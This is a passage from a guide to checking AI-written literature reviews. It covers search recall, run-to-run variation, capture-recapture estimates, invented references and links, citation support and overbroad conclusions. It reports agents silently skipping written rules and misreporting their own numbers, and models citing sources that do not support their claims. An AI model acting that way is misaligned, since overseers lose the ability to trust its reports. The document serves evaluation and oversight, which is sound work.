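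Looking for passing mentions is an unusual task, and an ordinary review could omit most of those 84 articles without harm. But the tools also missed important work. Each found between 4 and 12 of the 18 substantial articles. Even together, they missed one of the four specifically about the plume.

Al Kalbani and colleagues attribute the failures more to access than to ability because they could trace many of them to particular barriers. Web of Science requires a subscription and covers only titles, abstracts and keywords. It returned 11 results for the phrase, compared with 183 from Google Scholar, which searches full texts. But Google Scholar blocked Codex with a test meant to keep out bots, and cut Claude Code off after 15 results. The American Meteorological Society's website refused Claude Code's requests, so the agent found none of the society's 11 articles, even though they become free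 to read a year after publication. Codex could access the site and found eight.

Many older articles in the journal *Weather* are available only as scanned images, so a search can't match a phrase inside them. The five tools found two of the 11 *Weather* articles from before 2005, compared with seven of the 11 from other journals.

The login test is the strongest evidence for their view. With the same prompt as before, Codex found nearly twice as many articles and Claude Code more than five times as many. Most of the gain came from journals on the publisher Wiley's platform, where Codex went from 21 of 62 articles to 53 and Claude Code from 12 to 53. The gap between the two agents also shrank from 27 articles to three, which suggests that most of the original gap came from differences in access.

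Logging in gave the agents subscription access and also got them past websites that had blocked them, so the test can't separate these two effects. Lack of access doesn't explain every omission, because even with the login, Codex missed 20 articles and Claude Code missed 23. With the login, Claude Code found 93% of the articles from 2020 onward but only 39% of those from before 2000, so an overseer can't infer that a field is young because an AI-written review cites few old sources.

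### Recall in other tests

Adam (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Literature Search*, summarised 18 studies of 22 AI search tools and found that recall ranged from 0% to 97%, with a median of 17%. Recall depends heavily on what the researchers expected the tools to find.

*ReportBench* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared AI-written reports with the reference lists of 100 published surveys. OpenAI's deep research agent found 3.3% of the references and Google's found 3.6%. But the surveys cited 153 works on average and OpenAI's reports only about ten, so OpenAI's recall (the share of references found) could not have exceeded about 6.5% even if every citation had matched. The paper treats recall as a secondary measure for this kind of test, partly because many references in a survey support the same point.

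*TaxoBench* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar test with 72 surveys of research on language models. The best of seven agents found 21% of the papers the experts had cited. The best of three newer agents, tested later, found 25%, but the newer agents found more mainly by listing more papers, including more irrelevant ones.

A survey's reference list is an imperfect yardstick because authors also cite software, classic papers and other work that isn't directly on the topic. In *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation* (2026), an AI judge rated 86% to 88% of the papers chosen by the best automated systems as at least moderately relevant, but only 51% of the papers cited by human authors.

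Tests with narrower targets are fairer. In *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature*, Romanov, Bax and Niederer (2026) asked seven agents for up to 20 early papers on how calcium binds to a heart protein. The target was the 19 papers behind one table in a 2006 review, so the 20-paper limit allowed a perfect score. Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest average recall, at 54%, followed by GPT-5.5 at 39%. In *Comparing Manual and ChatGPT Deep Research on Systematic Search and Selection*, ChatGPT found 48% of the relevant articles on a question about dental implants.

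Human searches usually do better, but the comparison is often biased in their favour. In the test by Lau and Golder, Elicit's recall averaged 39.5% across four reviews, compared with 94.5% for the original searches. Elicit also found 11 eligible publications that the original reviewers had missed. Neither figure counts publications that both searches missed, so both may be too high. Elicit reports that its abstract screening keeps 97% of the relevant papers, but that figure excludes papers its search never found.

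High average recall can also hide lower recall in individual reviews. In *Optimal database combinations for literature searches in systematic reviews*, a combination of three databases found 96% of the references across many reviews, but it would have missed more than 5% of the references for about a third of the reviews.

Citation fidelity is a poor guide to recall, the share of relevant papers that a review cites. In *On-Device Deep Research at 4B*, Chaganti (2026) varied how much of each source a small language model could see. When the limit rose from 400 to 1,500 characters, the share of cited claims that their sources supported rose from 45% to 58%, but the model still cited only about 40% of the relevant papers. When Chaganti supplied the right papers instead of relying on the search, recall rose to about 60%, but the share of supported claims at 1,500 characters was again 58%.

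### Different sources from identical prompts

An agent can also produce very different reference lists for the same question. Pykälä and Kaski (2026), in *Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System*, ran Google's agent ten times on one cybersecurity prompt. They compared the reports in pairs using the Jaccard index, which is the number of items two lists share divided by the number of distinct items across both. The median for citations was just over 0.01. The typical report cited 79 web addresses, and two reports of that length would get about this score if they shared only two (2/156 ≈ 0.013).

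Agreement between the reports was somewhat higher for the organisations, products and other named things they discussed, with a median of 0.12. New names were still appearing in the tenth run. But different web pages can support the same claim, so the reports' conclusions may have varied less than their citations.

Results also varied when the set of papers to find was fixed. In the study by Romanov and colleagues, Opus 4.8 found between 37% and 74% of the 19 papers over five runs, and Gemini 3.1 Pro found between 5% and 37%. GPT-5.5's results varied much less. In *Auditing GenAI Literature Search Workflows*, Kudelka (2026) found that formal database queries made the results of four AI tools easier to check than plain-language prompts did, but repeated runs still produced different sets of papers.

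Part of the variation comes from the agent itself. *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation* (2026) ran 739 questions ten times each with the same model, tools and documents. The searches still differed, because a language model picks its next step partly at random. Search engines add more variation. *DR Tulu* (2025) repeated the same Google queries and found that the results differed noticeably within a short time and more after a week.

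Chance could have affected the Spanish plume results, since each tool ran only once under each condition. Codex's recall was 39 percentage points higher with the login, about the same as the gap between Opus 4.8's best and worst runs in the calcium test. But chance probably doesn't explain the whole gain, because Claude Code's recall rose by 63 points and both agents gained most on the same publisher's platform.

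### Checks for the overseer

Before reading the review, the overseer or a specialist can list some articles that a good search should find. *Existing evidence on the impact of changes in marine ecosystem structure* used a list of 30. Its search found 25 in Web of Science and 29 across all sources. Of the five missed in Web of Science, two didn't match the search terms and three weren't in the database. But the researchers had adjusted the terms to catch these same articles, so 29 out of 30 probably overstates how well the search did on the rest of the literature. A fair test needs articles that nobody used to design the search.

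A short list can't show that recall is high. If a search finds each relevant article with probability *r*, independently of the others, it finds all ten articles on a list with probability *r*¹⁰. This is about 5% when *r* is 0.74, so a perfect score on ten articles is good evidence only that recall is above roughly 74%. Specialists also tend to list famous articles, which may be easier to find. The five plume tools together found three of the four central articles, but only 57 of all 102.

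The overseer can also run an independent search, preferably through a library login and in a database the agent didn't use. In *Modular literature review*, researchers ran 29 extra searches to test their own method and found four records they would otherwise have missed, including one they had wrongly rejected during screening. Repeating a whole search takes a long time, though. In the dental implant study, ChatGPT took 19 minutes and the two human reviewers took 13 and 15 hours. An overseer with less time could search only for evidence on the claims that the conclusion depends on.

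The overseer should spend some of that time looking for contrary findings. For the falls review, they could search for "no reduction in falls" as well as "prevents falls", and check trial registers for completed trials without published results. A contrary study may be weak, so it does not refute the conclusion by itself. The overseer should judge its quality, add it to the evidence and ask whether the conclusion still follows.

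Finally, the overseer should demand a full list of what the agent screened, with a reason for each rejection and a record of the pages it couldn't open. Elicit provided such a list, so Lau and Golder could see that it had found but rejected 34 publications that the human reviewers had included. It rejected one that met every criterion because the publication scored 4.8 and the cut-off required more than 4.8. Nobody can check the 19 plume articles that Gemini left unnamed this way.

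This list should come from the program's logs, not from the agent's own account. *PARIS* reports that an agent can silently skip a rule that exists only as a written instruction, and that the numbers agents write are the least reliable part of a run.

### Estimating how much is missing

An overseer can use the results of two searches to estimate how many relevant papers both missed. Ecologists developed the method, called *capture-recapture*, to count wild animals by marking some, releasing them and seeing how many turn up in a second catch.

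Suppose one search finds 40 relevant papers and another finds 30, with 20 in common. The first search found 20 of the second search's 30 papers, or two-thirds. If the searches are independent, the first should also have found about two-thirds of all the relevant papers. Its 40 papers are then two-thirds of the total, which must be about

40 × 30 / 20 = 60.

Together the searches found 40 + 30 − 20 = 50 different papers, so about ten are still missing.

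*Use of the capture-recapture technique* (Spoor, Airey and colleagues, 1996) gives a version that works better for small numbers, with a formula for its uncertainty. In this example, it gives almost the same estimate, with a 95% confidence interval from about 50 to 70 papers, so the two searches may have missed almost nothing or as many as 20 papers. Spoor and colleagues used the method on one medical journal, which they searched both by database and by hand, and estimated that it contained 160 relevant articles, of which they had missed two. *Capture-mark-recapture to estimate the number of missed articles for systematic reviews* applies the method to a review of trauma care with 40 articles and estimates that three were missing.

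Two AI tools are unlikely to be independent, because the same barriers can stop both. Suppose another 42 relevant papers are behind a paywall that blocks both searches, bringing the true total to 102. The searches still find 40 and 30 papers with 20 in common, so the estimate is still 60. It covers only the papers that the searches could reach.

The Spanish plume results show a similar error. Codex found 42 articles without the login and ChatGPT found 40. All five tools together found only 57, so these two must have shared at least 42 + 40 − 57 = 25 articles. The estimated total is therefore at most 42 × 40 / 25, or about 67. An overseer would conclude that the five tools had missed at most about ten articles, but they had missed 45. Two independent searches would have shared only about 16 of the 102 articles.

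Capture-recapture works better with searches that have different weaknesses. Bennett, Latham and colleagues used electronic databases, experts and hand searching in *Capture-recapture is a potentially useful method for assessing publication bias*. An overseer could compare the agent's list with a specialist's own collection of papers or a librarian's search. But if the searches cover different material, for example if one finds mostly free articles and the other mostly subscription ones, the estimate will be too high because they will have few papers in common.

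## Citation fidelity: whether sources exist and say what is claimed

A complete set of sources is of little use if the review misreports them. An overseer can run five checks on each citation, listed from easiest to hardest. The examples come from the invented falls review.

| Check | A citation that fails it |
|---|---|
| The source exists | The footnote names a trial that nobody ran |
| The link opens | The trial is real, but the address leads to an error page |
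| The source is on topic | The link opens a trial of a blood pressure drug |
| The source supports the claim | The review reports fewer falls, but the trial found no difference |
| The source supports the claim as strongly as the review states it | The review reports that the supplement prevents falls, but the trial's authors concluded only that it might |

A program can look up a title or open a link in seconds, and a language model can usually tell whether a page is on topic. Judging support and strength requires a person or an AI judge to find the relevant passage and compare it closely with the claim. *MuninAI* (2026) describes a framework called CiteTracer, which similarly uses separate tests for whether a source exists and whether it supports the claim.

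A citation can fail an easy check and still pass a harder one. For example, its link may be dead even though the paper exists and supports the claim.

### Quotation errors by human authors

Human authors also misreport sources, so the fair comparison for an AI system is their error rate. Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, pooled 46 studies in which researchers checked a total of about 32,000 quotations against their sources. A quotation here is any statement that an article attributes to a source, whether or not it uses the source's words. On average, the researchers judged 16.9% of the quotations wrong (95% confidence interval 14.1% to 20.0%).

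About half of the errors were major, meaning that the article seriously misrepresented its source. For example, one article stated that people with Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder, have an intact immediate memory span, but its sources did not mention the syndrome. A typical minor error was to write "42 patients" when the source described 42 abscesses in 40 patients. Many of the studies also counted it as an error to cite a review for a finding from somebody else's research.

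The quotation error rate has not improved since the 1980s. The 25.4% reported in *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015) may suggest otherwise, because many of the older studies divided errors by references, and authors often cite the same reference more than once. If an article cites each of 100 references 1.56 times, which is the average, and makes 25 errors, the error rate is 25% per reference but only 16% per quotation. When Baethge and Jergas recalculated their 2015 result with estimated numbers of quotations, it fell to 17.0%. Mogull (2017), in *Accuracy of cited “facts” in medical research articles*, made a similar correction and got 14.5%.

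Error rates vary so much between studies that a new study could plausibly find anything from 5% to 46%. The average is therefore a poor guide to any particular field, and a journal's prestige hardly helps predict its error rate. But raters agree fairly well on what counts as an error. Their kappa averaged 0.73 in the seven studies that reported it, well above the figures Hartling and colleagues found for overall GRADE ratings.

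GPTZero found that 14 of the 33 citations it could judge in KPMG's report were unsupported. At the average rate for major errors, 33 citations would contain about three such errors.

Errors can also build up as authors cite one another. Greenberg (2009) showed that repeated citation can give a claim more authority than the evidence justifies. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* describes the same pattern in research on removing bowel tumours that have spread to the lungs. Researchers mapped the citations between 51 follow-up studies of this surgery and 21 other papers. Authors who believed in the operation cited each other heavily, but a paper questioning whether it worked received only two citations.

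The map confirmed three of Greenberg's mechanisms: authors neglected papers that weakened the belief, repeated it in papers with no relevant data, and in some cases turned a hypothesis into a fact "through citation alone". Suppose one author suggests that the supplement in the falls review might strengthen muscles. A second writes that it "may strengthen muscles" and cites the first, and a third writes that it "strengthens muscles" and cites the second. A checker who compares the third paper with the second will find only a small exaggeration, and will have to go back to the first to discover that nobody measured muscle strength.

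A literature can neglect contrary papers even when every citation in it is accurate. An AI agent that favours frequently repeated points is likely to neglect the same papers. *Micropublications* proposes a format in which authors cite individual claims instead of whole papers, so that readers can trace each claim back to the original data and methods. Without such a format, the overseer has to trace claims by hand, which is practical only for the most important ones.

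### References that do not exist

Misquotation is an old problem, but references to nonexistent papers became common only after people began writing with AI. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from three preprint collections (arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN) and PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles. The researchers searched for each title in two large databases, used a language model to discard items that were not academic works, and looked up the rest in Google Scholar.

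Even before ChatGPT, some real titles had no match in the databases because of formatting errors or missing records. The share of unmatched titles was stable until late 2022 and then rose sharply. Zhao and colleagues treated the earlier level as ordinary error and counted only the increase above it as invented references. By August 2025, that increase was 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN, which covers mainly the social sciences and law.

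The four collections gained an estimated 146,932 invented references in 2025. This figure is a projection from data that ended in August, not a count of known fakes. Nearly two-thirds of the monthly total in August came from PubMed Central, where only a tenth of the papers had been examined.

Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues tried to identify individual fake references in an audit published in The Lancet in May 2026. They found 4,046 in 2,810 biomedical articles, according to the University of Eastern Finland, where one of the researchers works. Publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of those articles. The share of papers with at least one fake reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis*.

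*Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) compares the two audits. The PubMed Central papers in Zhao and colleagues' audit had about 51 references each, so a rate of 0.27% means about 0.14 invented references per paper. The figures from Topaz's team imply about 0.003 per paper in 2025, more than 40 times fewer.

Much of the gap probably comes from what Topaz's team left out. They excluded references without PubMed identifiers, according to Practical Neurology, and an invented paper is less likely to have one. They also estimated how many of the references they flagged were fake, but not how many fakes they missed. Zhao and colleagues' estimate could be too high if authors also began citing more real works that the databases don't cover. Both teams found that the sharpest rise began in mid-2024, so the trend is more certain than the total.

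Peer review catches few of these references. Zhao and colleagues tracked 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that were later published in journals and found that 85% of the invented references remained. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) examines 100 invented references in 53 papers that had each passed three to five reviewers at NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) covers language technology conferences, where the number of affected papers rose from 20 in 2024 to 275 in 2025, or 2.6% of the total.

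Most affected papers contain only a few invented references among many real ones, so a spot check can easily miss them. If two of a review's 50 references are invented, someone who looks up five at random has an 81% chance of seeing neither. Having a program look up every title makes more sense.

A failed lookup is only a reason to investigate the reference. In *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), researchers examined 464 suspicious references from computing education papers by hand and confirmed that 30 were invented. A wrong DOI (the permanent identifier publishers give a paper) is also weak evidence that a reference was invented. According to *MuninAI*, Rao and Callison-Burch found that the DOI was consistently the least accurate field in AI-generated reference entries.

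A lookup can also find a source that doesn't exist. Zhao and colleagues found that Google Scholar lists a growing number of works only because other papers cite them. Their own method accepted a title if several papers had cited it, so it would have missed a fake citation that many authors had copied. Opening the paper itself is the safest check.

### Dead and invented links

Deep research agents mostly cite web addresses, and they can invent those as well. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested the links that ten AI systems gave in answer to research questions. When a link didn't open, the researchers looked for it in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. They classed the link as stale if the archive had a copy and as hallucinated if it didn't.

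Depending on the system, 5% to 18% of the links failed to open and 3% to 13% were hallucinated. Google's deep research agent, running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, had the highest rates of both. About 10% of the links from OpenAI's agent failed to open, but roughly two-thirds of those had once worked, which suggests that the agent had found real pages through an out-of-date index.

The hallucination rates that Rao and colleagues describe as conservative could be too high, because the archive is incomplete and a real page it never saved would count as hallucinated. The finding that links fail to open doesn't depend on the archive.

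The ten systems are now old, but somewhat newer models had similar rates. In a larger test, 8.5% of GPT-5.1's links failed, as did 9.4% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's and 4.2% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Claude's rate was 4.0% in mathematics and 17.4% in medicine.

Most of these failures are easy to prevent. Rao and colleagues gave the three models a short program that tests whether a link is dead, and let them correct their answers. The share of links that the program confirmed as broken fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude. The program couldn't classify another 10% to 20% of the links, mainly because of paywalls and sites that block automated visitors. Most of a sample of these links were live. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, did much worse because it kept proposing links that the program had already rejected.

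The experiment measured only whether links worked. An agent that replaces a dead link with any working page on the same topic would score as well as one that finds the right source. As companies build such tools into their products, a working link will become even weaker evidence that the citation is sound.

### Whether the source supports the claim

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, compared easy citation checks with harder ones. The researchers, who work at the accounting firm PwC, had 14 models answer 130 research questions with cited reports. A program split each report into sentences, matched them with citations and opened every link. An AI judge then decided whether the page was on topic and whether it supported the sentence. The table gives the percentage of citations that passed each check for some of the models.

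| Model | Link opened | On topic | Supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7 | 95.7 | 76.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9 | 91.1 | 68.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3 | 92.3 | 58.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2 | 83.9 | 54.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1 | 80.7 | 48.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0 | 93.7 | 47.7 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3 | 87.4 | 38.9 |

Links opened more than 94% of the time for 12 of the 14 models, but even among the leading commercial models, the share of citations that supported the sentence citing them ranged from 39% to 77%. Working links and on-topic sources were a poor guide to which model to trust. All of GPT-5.4's links opened and it had one of the best scores for staying on topic, but only about half of its on-topic citations supported the sentence. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 both did worse than their predecessors.

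In a second experiment, Onweller and colleagues varied how many times an agent could call its search tools. The sources supported 79% of GPT-5.4's cited claims with a limit of two calls, 46% with a limit of ten, and 17% with a limit of 150. For Opus 4.6, the figures were 80%, 74% and 58%. Links still opened and pages were still on topic more than 92% of the time.

Onweller and colleagues think that the models mix up facts from different pages as the number of pages grows. This fits Hirsch and colleagues' finding that agents make few mistakes when summarising one page but many when merging several. The overseer therefore faces a dilemma, because more searching should improve selection but may make the citations less accurate.

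### How the method affects these figures

The low support rates depend partly on how Onweller and colleagues matched sentences with citations. Their program assigned uncited sentences to the next citation in the passage. Suppose a paragraph has four sentences and one footnote at the end, which supports the last sentence. The other three sentences are the agent's own comments. A reader might consider the footnote correct, but the program would record one supported claim and three unsupported ones.

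This rule could also explain some of the decline in the support rate as agents search more. If agents that search more write longer passages between citations, the program will assign more sentences to each source, and the support rate will fall even if the agents misreport nothing. The researchers could test this by scoring only the sentences that carry their own citation. The rule is defensible, though, because many readers also assume a footnote covers the whole passage. Baethge and Jergas advise authors to put each reference right beside the claim it supports, which would remove the ambiguity.

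The AI judge is another source of error. Onweller and colleagues calibrated it by reviewing 50 to 100 of its verdicts by hand, which is too few to measure its accuracy precisely. If people agreed with 80% of the verdicts, the 95% confidence interval for the judge's accuracy would be about 72% to 88% with 100 verdicts and about 69% to 91% with 50.

A judge that makes mistakes will also misstate the support rate. In general,

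measured support = true support × P(accepts | supported) + (1 − true support) × P(accepts | unsupported).

If sources support 80% of a model's claims, and the judge accepts 80% of the supported claims and 10% of the unsupported ones, the measured support rate is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 66%. The judge might well reject good citations, because it had to mark a claim as unsupported if it was uncertain. It saw only the first 5,000 characters of a page, or about two printed pages, when checking whether the page was on topic. If the same limit applied when it checked support, it would have missed any evidence further down.

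These problems affect the absolute rates more than the comparison between models, since the same judge and rules applied to every model. They also make it hard to compare AI systems with human authors. The human error rate of 17% covers statements that authors explicitly attributed to a source, and the people who checked them could read the whole paper. The support rates for AI models imply error rates of 23% to 61%, but part of the difference from the human rate may come from the stricter test. The models also ran inside the researchers' own agent, so the results may not apply to commercial products.

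### Supported claims with the wrong citation

A cited source can fail to support a claim that another source on the list does support. *DeepTRACE*, an audit of AI search tools and deep research agents by Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues, separated unsupported citations from unsupported claims. For each answer, they made a grid with a row for every statement and a column for every source. They marked which sources each statement cited, then had an AI judge mark which sources supported it.

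The paper's example answer has five sources and seven citations. Four of the seven citations lead to a source that supports the statement, so citation accuracy is 57%. But of the six statements relevant to the user's question, only one has no support in any of the five sources. Most of the bad citations could therefore be repaired with sources the agent had already found.

In the real audit, which covered systems such as GPT-5's deep research mode, citation accuracy ranged from 40% to 80%. The share of statements that no listed source supported was 75% for You.com's deep research agent and 97.5% for Perplexity's. The Perplexity figure is hard to reconcile with a citation accuracy of at least 40% unless most of the agent's statements had no citation. That would be strange for a cited report, so an extraction or judging error may have inflated the figure.

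The judge's verdicts in this audit had a correlation of only 0.62 with human verdicts on the 100 statements that both checked. The researchers also left out about 15% of the sources because a program could not open them.

Hirsch and colleagues provide better evidence on why citations go wrong, because they separate hallucinations, which the agent's input did not fully support, from mistakes in the citations alone. Only about 31% of the errors traced to AI-Q's lead agent were hallucinations. In the rest, the agent used uncited notes, left out the citation or cited only some of the sources it had relied on. Since the lead agent accounted for 85% of the errors in AI-Q's reports, its citation mistakes made up about 58% of all errors (0.85 × 0.69). In these cases the sentence matched what the lead agent had read, though an earlier agent could still have got it wrong.

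Instructing the lead agent not to use uncited information can prevent some of these mistakes, and was one of two changes that improved AI-Q's citations. Before rejecting a claim, an overseer who has the agent's logs can also search the pages the agent read. If one of those pages contains the evidence, the overseer only has to correct the footnote. If none does, the agent probably invented the claim or distorted something it had read.

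### Support and truth

An accurate citation shows that the source supports the claim, but the claim may still be false. The falls review can illustrate all four combinations of whether the source supports a claim and whether the claim is true.

| | The claim is true | The claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| The cited source supports it | The review correctly reports a sound trial | The review correctly reports a trial that the fishy pills biased |
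| The cited source does not support it | The figure is right, but the footnote leads to the wrong trial | The review has swapped the trial's columns |

A checker who only compares claims with their footnotes will approve a claim that accurately reports a biased trial and reject a correct figure that has the wrong footnote. If the checker only asks whether claims are true, they will accept the figure but may never notice the footnote error. The wrong footnote matters less for the conclusion, but it leaves the next reader unable to verify the claim.

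*CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, November 2026), a test of deep research reports, records separate verdicts on whether a claim's cited sources support it and whether the claim is true. An AI checker reads the cited sources and decides whether they support the claim fully, support it in part, contradict it or don't settle the matter. The checker can use other sources to judge whether the claim is true, but its instructions forbid changing the citation verdict just because another source confirms the claim. The "in part" category also catches some exaggerations that a yes-or-no verdict would hide.

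In one case, a report by Gemini described the spinning cone column, a machine that removes alcohol from wine. The report gave the operating temperatures and stated that the process recovers all of the aroma, but it cited a study of a different technology, GoLo. The study was real and was about removing alcohol from wine, so the citation would have passed the three easiest checks. The description could still have been right, but the study was no evidence for it. The report's mark for that criterion fell from 4 to 3 out of 5.

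Wu and colleagues combine the two verdicts with the quality of the sources in a single score for evidence. ChatGPT's deep research agent with GPT-6 scored 86 out of 100, Claude Opus 5 scored 70 and Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 46. These models are newer than the ones Onweller and colleagues tested, but the scores are not percentages of supported claims, so they don't show whether sources now support claims more often.

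The evidence scores are also the least reliable part of the test. Wu and colleagues had a person compare 80 pairs of reports, and their system agreed with that person on which report had better evidence only 59% of the time, the lowest figure for any of the five qualities they measured. The system agreed with the person's overall preference on 69 of the 80 pairs, whether or not it checked the sources. The checks may still be useful, because the person didn't see the checker's findings and couldn't have preferred a report for its accurate citations without opening the sources.

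Wu and colleagues also found that their system sometimes lowered a score because the checker could not open a source. A paywall isn't evidence against a claim, just as a 6 in the Admiralty Code means that a report's truth can't be judged, not that the report is false. An overseer should record such citations as unchecked and, if the conclusion depends on them, get the full text through a library.

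## Inferential quality: unsound conclusions from sound sources

A review can cite every relevant paper, report each one correctly and still reach a conclusion that doesn't follow from them. To check for this, an overseer takes the reported findings as given and examines the steps from them to the conclusion. A review usually has far fewer of these steps than citations, but they are easy to miss because no footnote marks where the writer goes beyond the sources' findings.

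### Common faulty steps

In the sound version of the falls review, 24% of people who took the supplement fell within a year, compared with 30% of those who took the placebo. A review of those six trials, or of similar studies, could reach an unsound conclusion in several ways.

The review could extend the finding to people or conditions that nobody studied. One faulty version, for example, generalised from people with a deficiency to all older people. It would be the same mistake to conclude from year-long trials that the supplement prevents falls over a decade.

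A review could also present a correlation as a cause. Suppose the researchers had surveyed older people instead of running trials, and found that those who chose to take the supplement fell less often. People who take supplements may also exercise more or see better, so the survey wouldn't show that the supplement reduced falls.

Another mistake is to count studies instead of weighing them. Trials A to F all found similar reductions, from 4.8 to 7 percentage points, but the results of B and E fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. A review that counts only significant results as benefits would call the evidence mixed, four to two. Counting can also make evidence look too strong. If the review adds the large seventh trial and counts how many trials found a reduction, the result is six to one in favour of the supplement, even though the seventh trial has three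 times as many participants as the other six combined.

Treating dependent studies as independent makes a result look too certain. If the six trials were six analyses of the same 1,000 people, the range for the reduction would widen from four to eight points to roughly 0.5 to 11.5, and the supplement might do almost nothing.

Agreement among a review's sources isn't enough to declare a consensus. Consensus is about what researchers believe, and six trials with similar results don't show that. If 50 papers mention a supplement's benefits in their introductions but none of them tests it, they may agree only because nobody has tested it.

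Finally, a review can draw a conclusion from two findings that don't connect. One trial might show that the supplement raises the level of a vitamin in the blood, and another study might show that people with high levels of the vitamin have stronger legs. Neither study tested whether the supplement strengthens legs, but a review could honestly present that as a reasonable hypothesis for a new trial.

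### Widened findings in AI summaries

*Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) measured how often language models broaden the findings they summarize. It compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original 200 abstracts and 100 full medical articles, and looked for three changes in wording.

| Change | Original | AI summary |
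|---|---|---|
| A limited finding becomes a general one | Two weekly doses of dulaglutide beat a placebo at controlling blood sugar over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes | Dulaglutide is effective and safe for young people with type 2 diabetes |
| Past tense becomes present | Drinking caffeinated coffee did not lead to significantly more early heartbeats | Coffee does not significantly increase early heartbeats |
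| A description becomes advice | The results support using the Mediterranean diet in patients with heart disease | Doctors and patients should consider the diet a preferred approach |

The next table shows the percentage of the 100 medical abstracts, and of the newer models' summaries of them, that contain at least one of these broader statements. One prompt was only a request for a summary, and another added an instruction not to introduce inaccuracies.

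| Text | Simple prompt | Accuracy prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | – |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | – |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |

Asking for accuracy made most models worse. It roughly doubled the odds of a broader statement across all the models, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved. Reducing the randomness of the models' output to the lowest setting cut the odds by 76% compared with a typical setting.

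Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the AI summaries of the 100 full articles with summaries that specialists had written for other doctors in NEJM Journal Watch. The specialists generalised about as often as the original articles did, while the odds of generalising were 4.85 times as high for the AI summaries as for the specialists' (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). But this comparison included only GPT-4 models and DeepSeek, not Claude, whose summaries of abstracts did not differ significantly from the originals.

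These figures describe wording and don't show how many of the broader statements were unjustified. Many findings about coffee that are reported in the past tense are also true in the present tense, and the original paper already came close to recommending the Mediterranean diet. All ten models date from early 2025 or before, so the rates may not apply to current models. The result for the accuracy prompt is still a reason to test an instruction before relying on it.

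When a review states a finding more broadly than its source supports, the error can be one of citation fidelity or of inference. If everyone in trial A had a deficiency, "Trial A showed that the supplement prevents falls in older people" misreports the trial, while "the supplement prevents falls in older people" is the review's own conclusion. An overseer who compares each citation with its source should catch the misreport but could easily miss the conclusion, especially if it has no footnote.

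### Accuracy of findings and of syntheses

In *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) scored individual findings separately from statements that combine them. Kosmos is a system from the company Edison Scientific that spends up to 12 hours analysing a dataset and searching the literature, then writes reports. The researchers took 102 statements from three reports and sorted them by whether they came from data analysis, the literature or a synthesis of the two. Scientists then tried to confirm each statement with their own analysis or search, without seeing the code or papers that Kosmos cited.

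| Origin of the statement | Accurate | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% |
| Literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% |
| Synthesis | 11 of 19 | 57.9% |
| All | 81 of 102 | 79.4% |

(The counts follow from the published percentages, since no others fit.)

With only 19 synthesis statements, their true accuracy could be anywhere from about 36% to 77%. Chance alone would rarely produce such a large gap in accuracy between these statements and all the others, but the gap between synthesis and literature statements is less certain.

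The low figure for synthesis may partly reflect errors in the findings Kosmos combined, rather than bad reasoning. Suppose that each synthesis combines one result from the data with one from the literature, that their errors are independent, and that a synthesis is always wrong if either result is. Both results would be right about 70% of the time (0.855 × 0.821), so even perfect reasoning could not exceed that accuracy. To reach 57.9%, the reasoning would have to succeed in about 82% of the cases where both results were right (0.579 / 0.702). On these rough assumptions, Kosmos combined findings about as reliably as it reported the literature. To test this, scientists would have to judge each inference as if its inputs were correct, which they did not do here.

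Mitchener and colleagues describe one clear case of overreach. In a study of cooled mouse brains, Kosmos correctly found signs that cells were recycling nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA and RNA. But it also concluded that the cells were not making more of them from scratch. Settling that question would require measuring how fast the chemicals form, and the dataset only contained their levels at a single moment. The conclusion would go too far even if all the data and calculations were right.

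### Accurate quotation and overstated agreement

The Spanish plume study also contrasts accurate reporting with poor judgment. After the search tests, *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* gave the PDFs of all 102 articles about this weather pattern to the coding agents, Codex and Claude Code, and to NotebookLM, Google's assistant for answering questions about uploaded documents. Each tool filled in a database with one row per article, including a supporting quotation and the plume's role in the article.

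| | Codex | Claude Code | NotebookLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotations that matched word for word | 100 of 100 | 101 of 101 | 94 of 101 |
| Substantial articles recognised | 18 of 18 | 18 of 18 | 18 of 18 |
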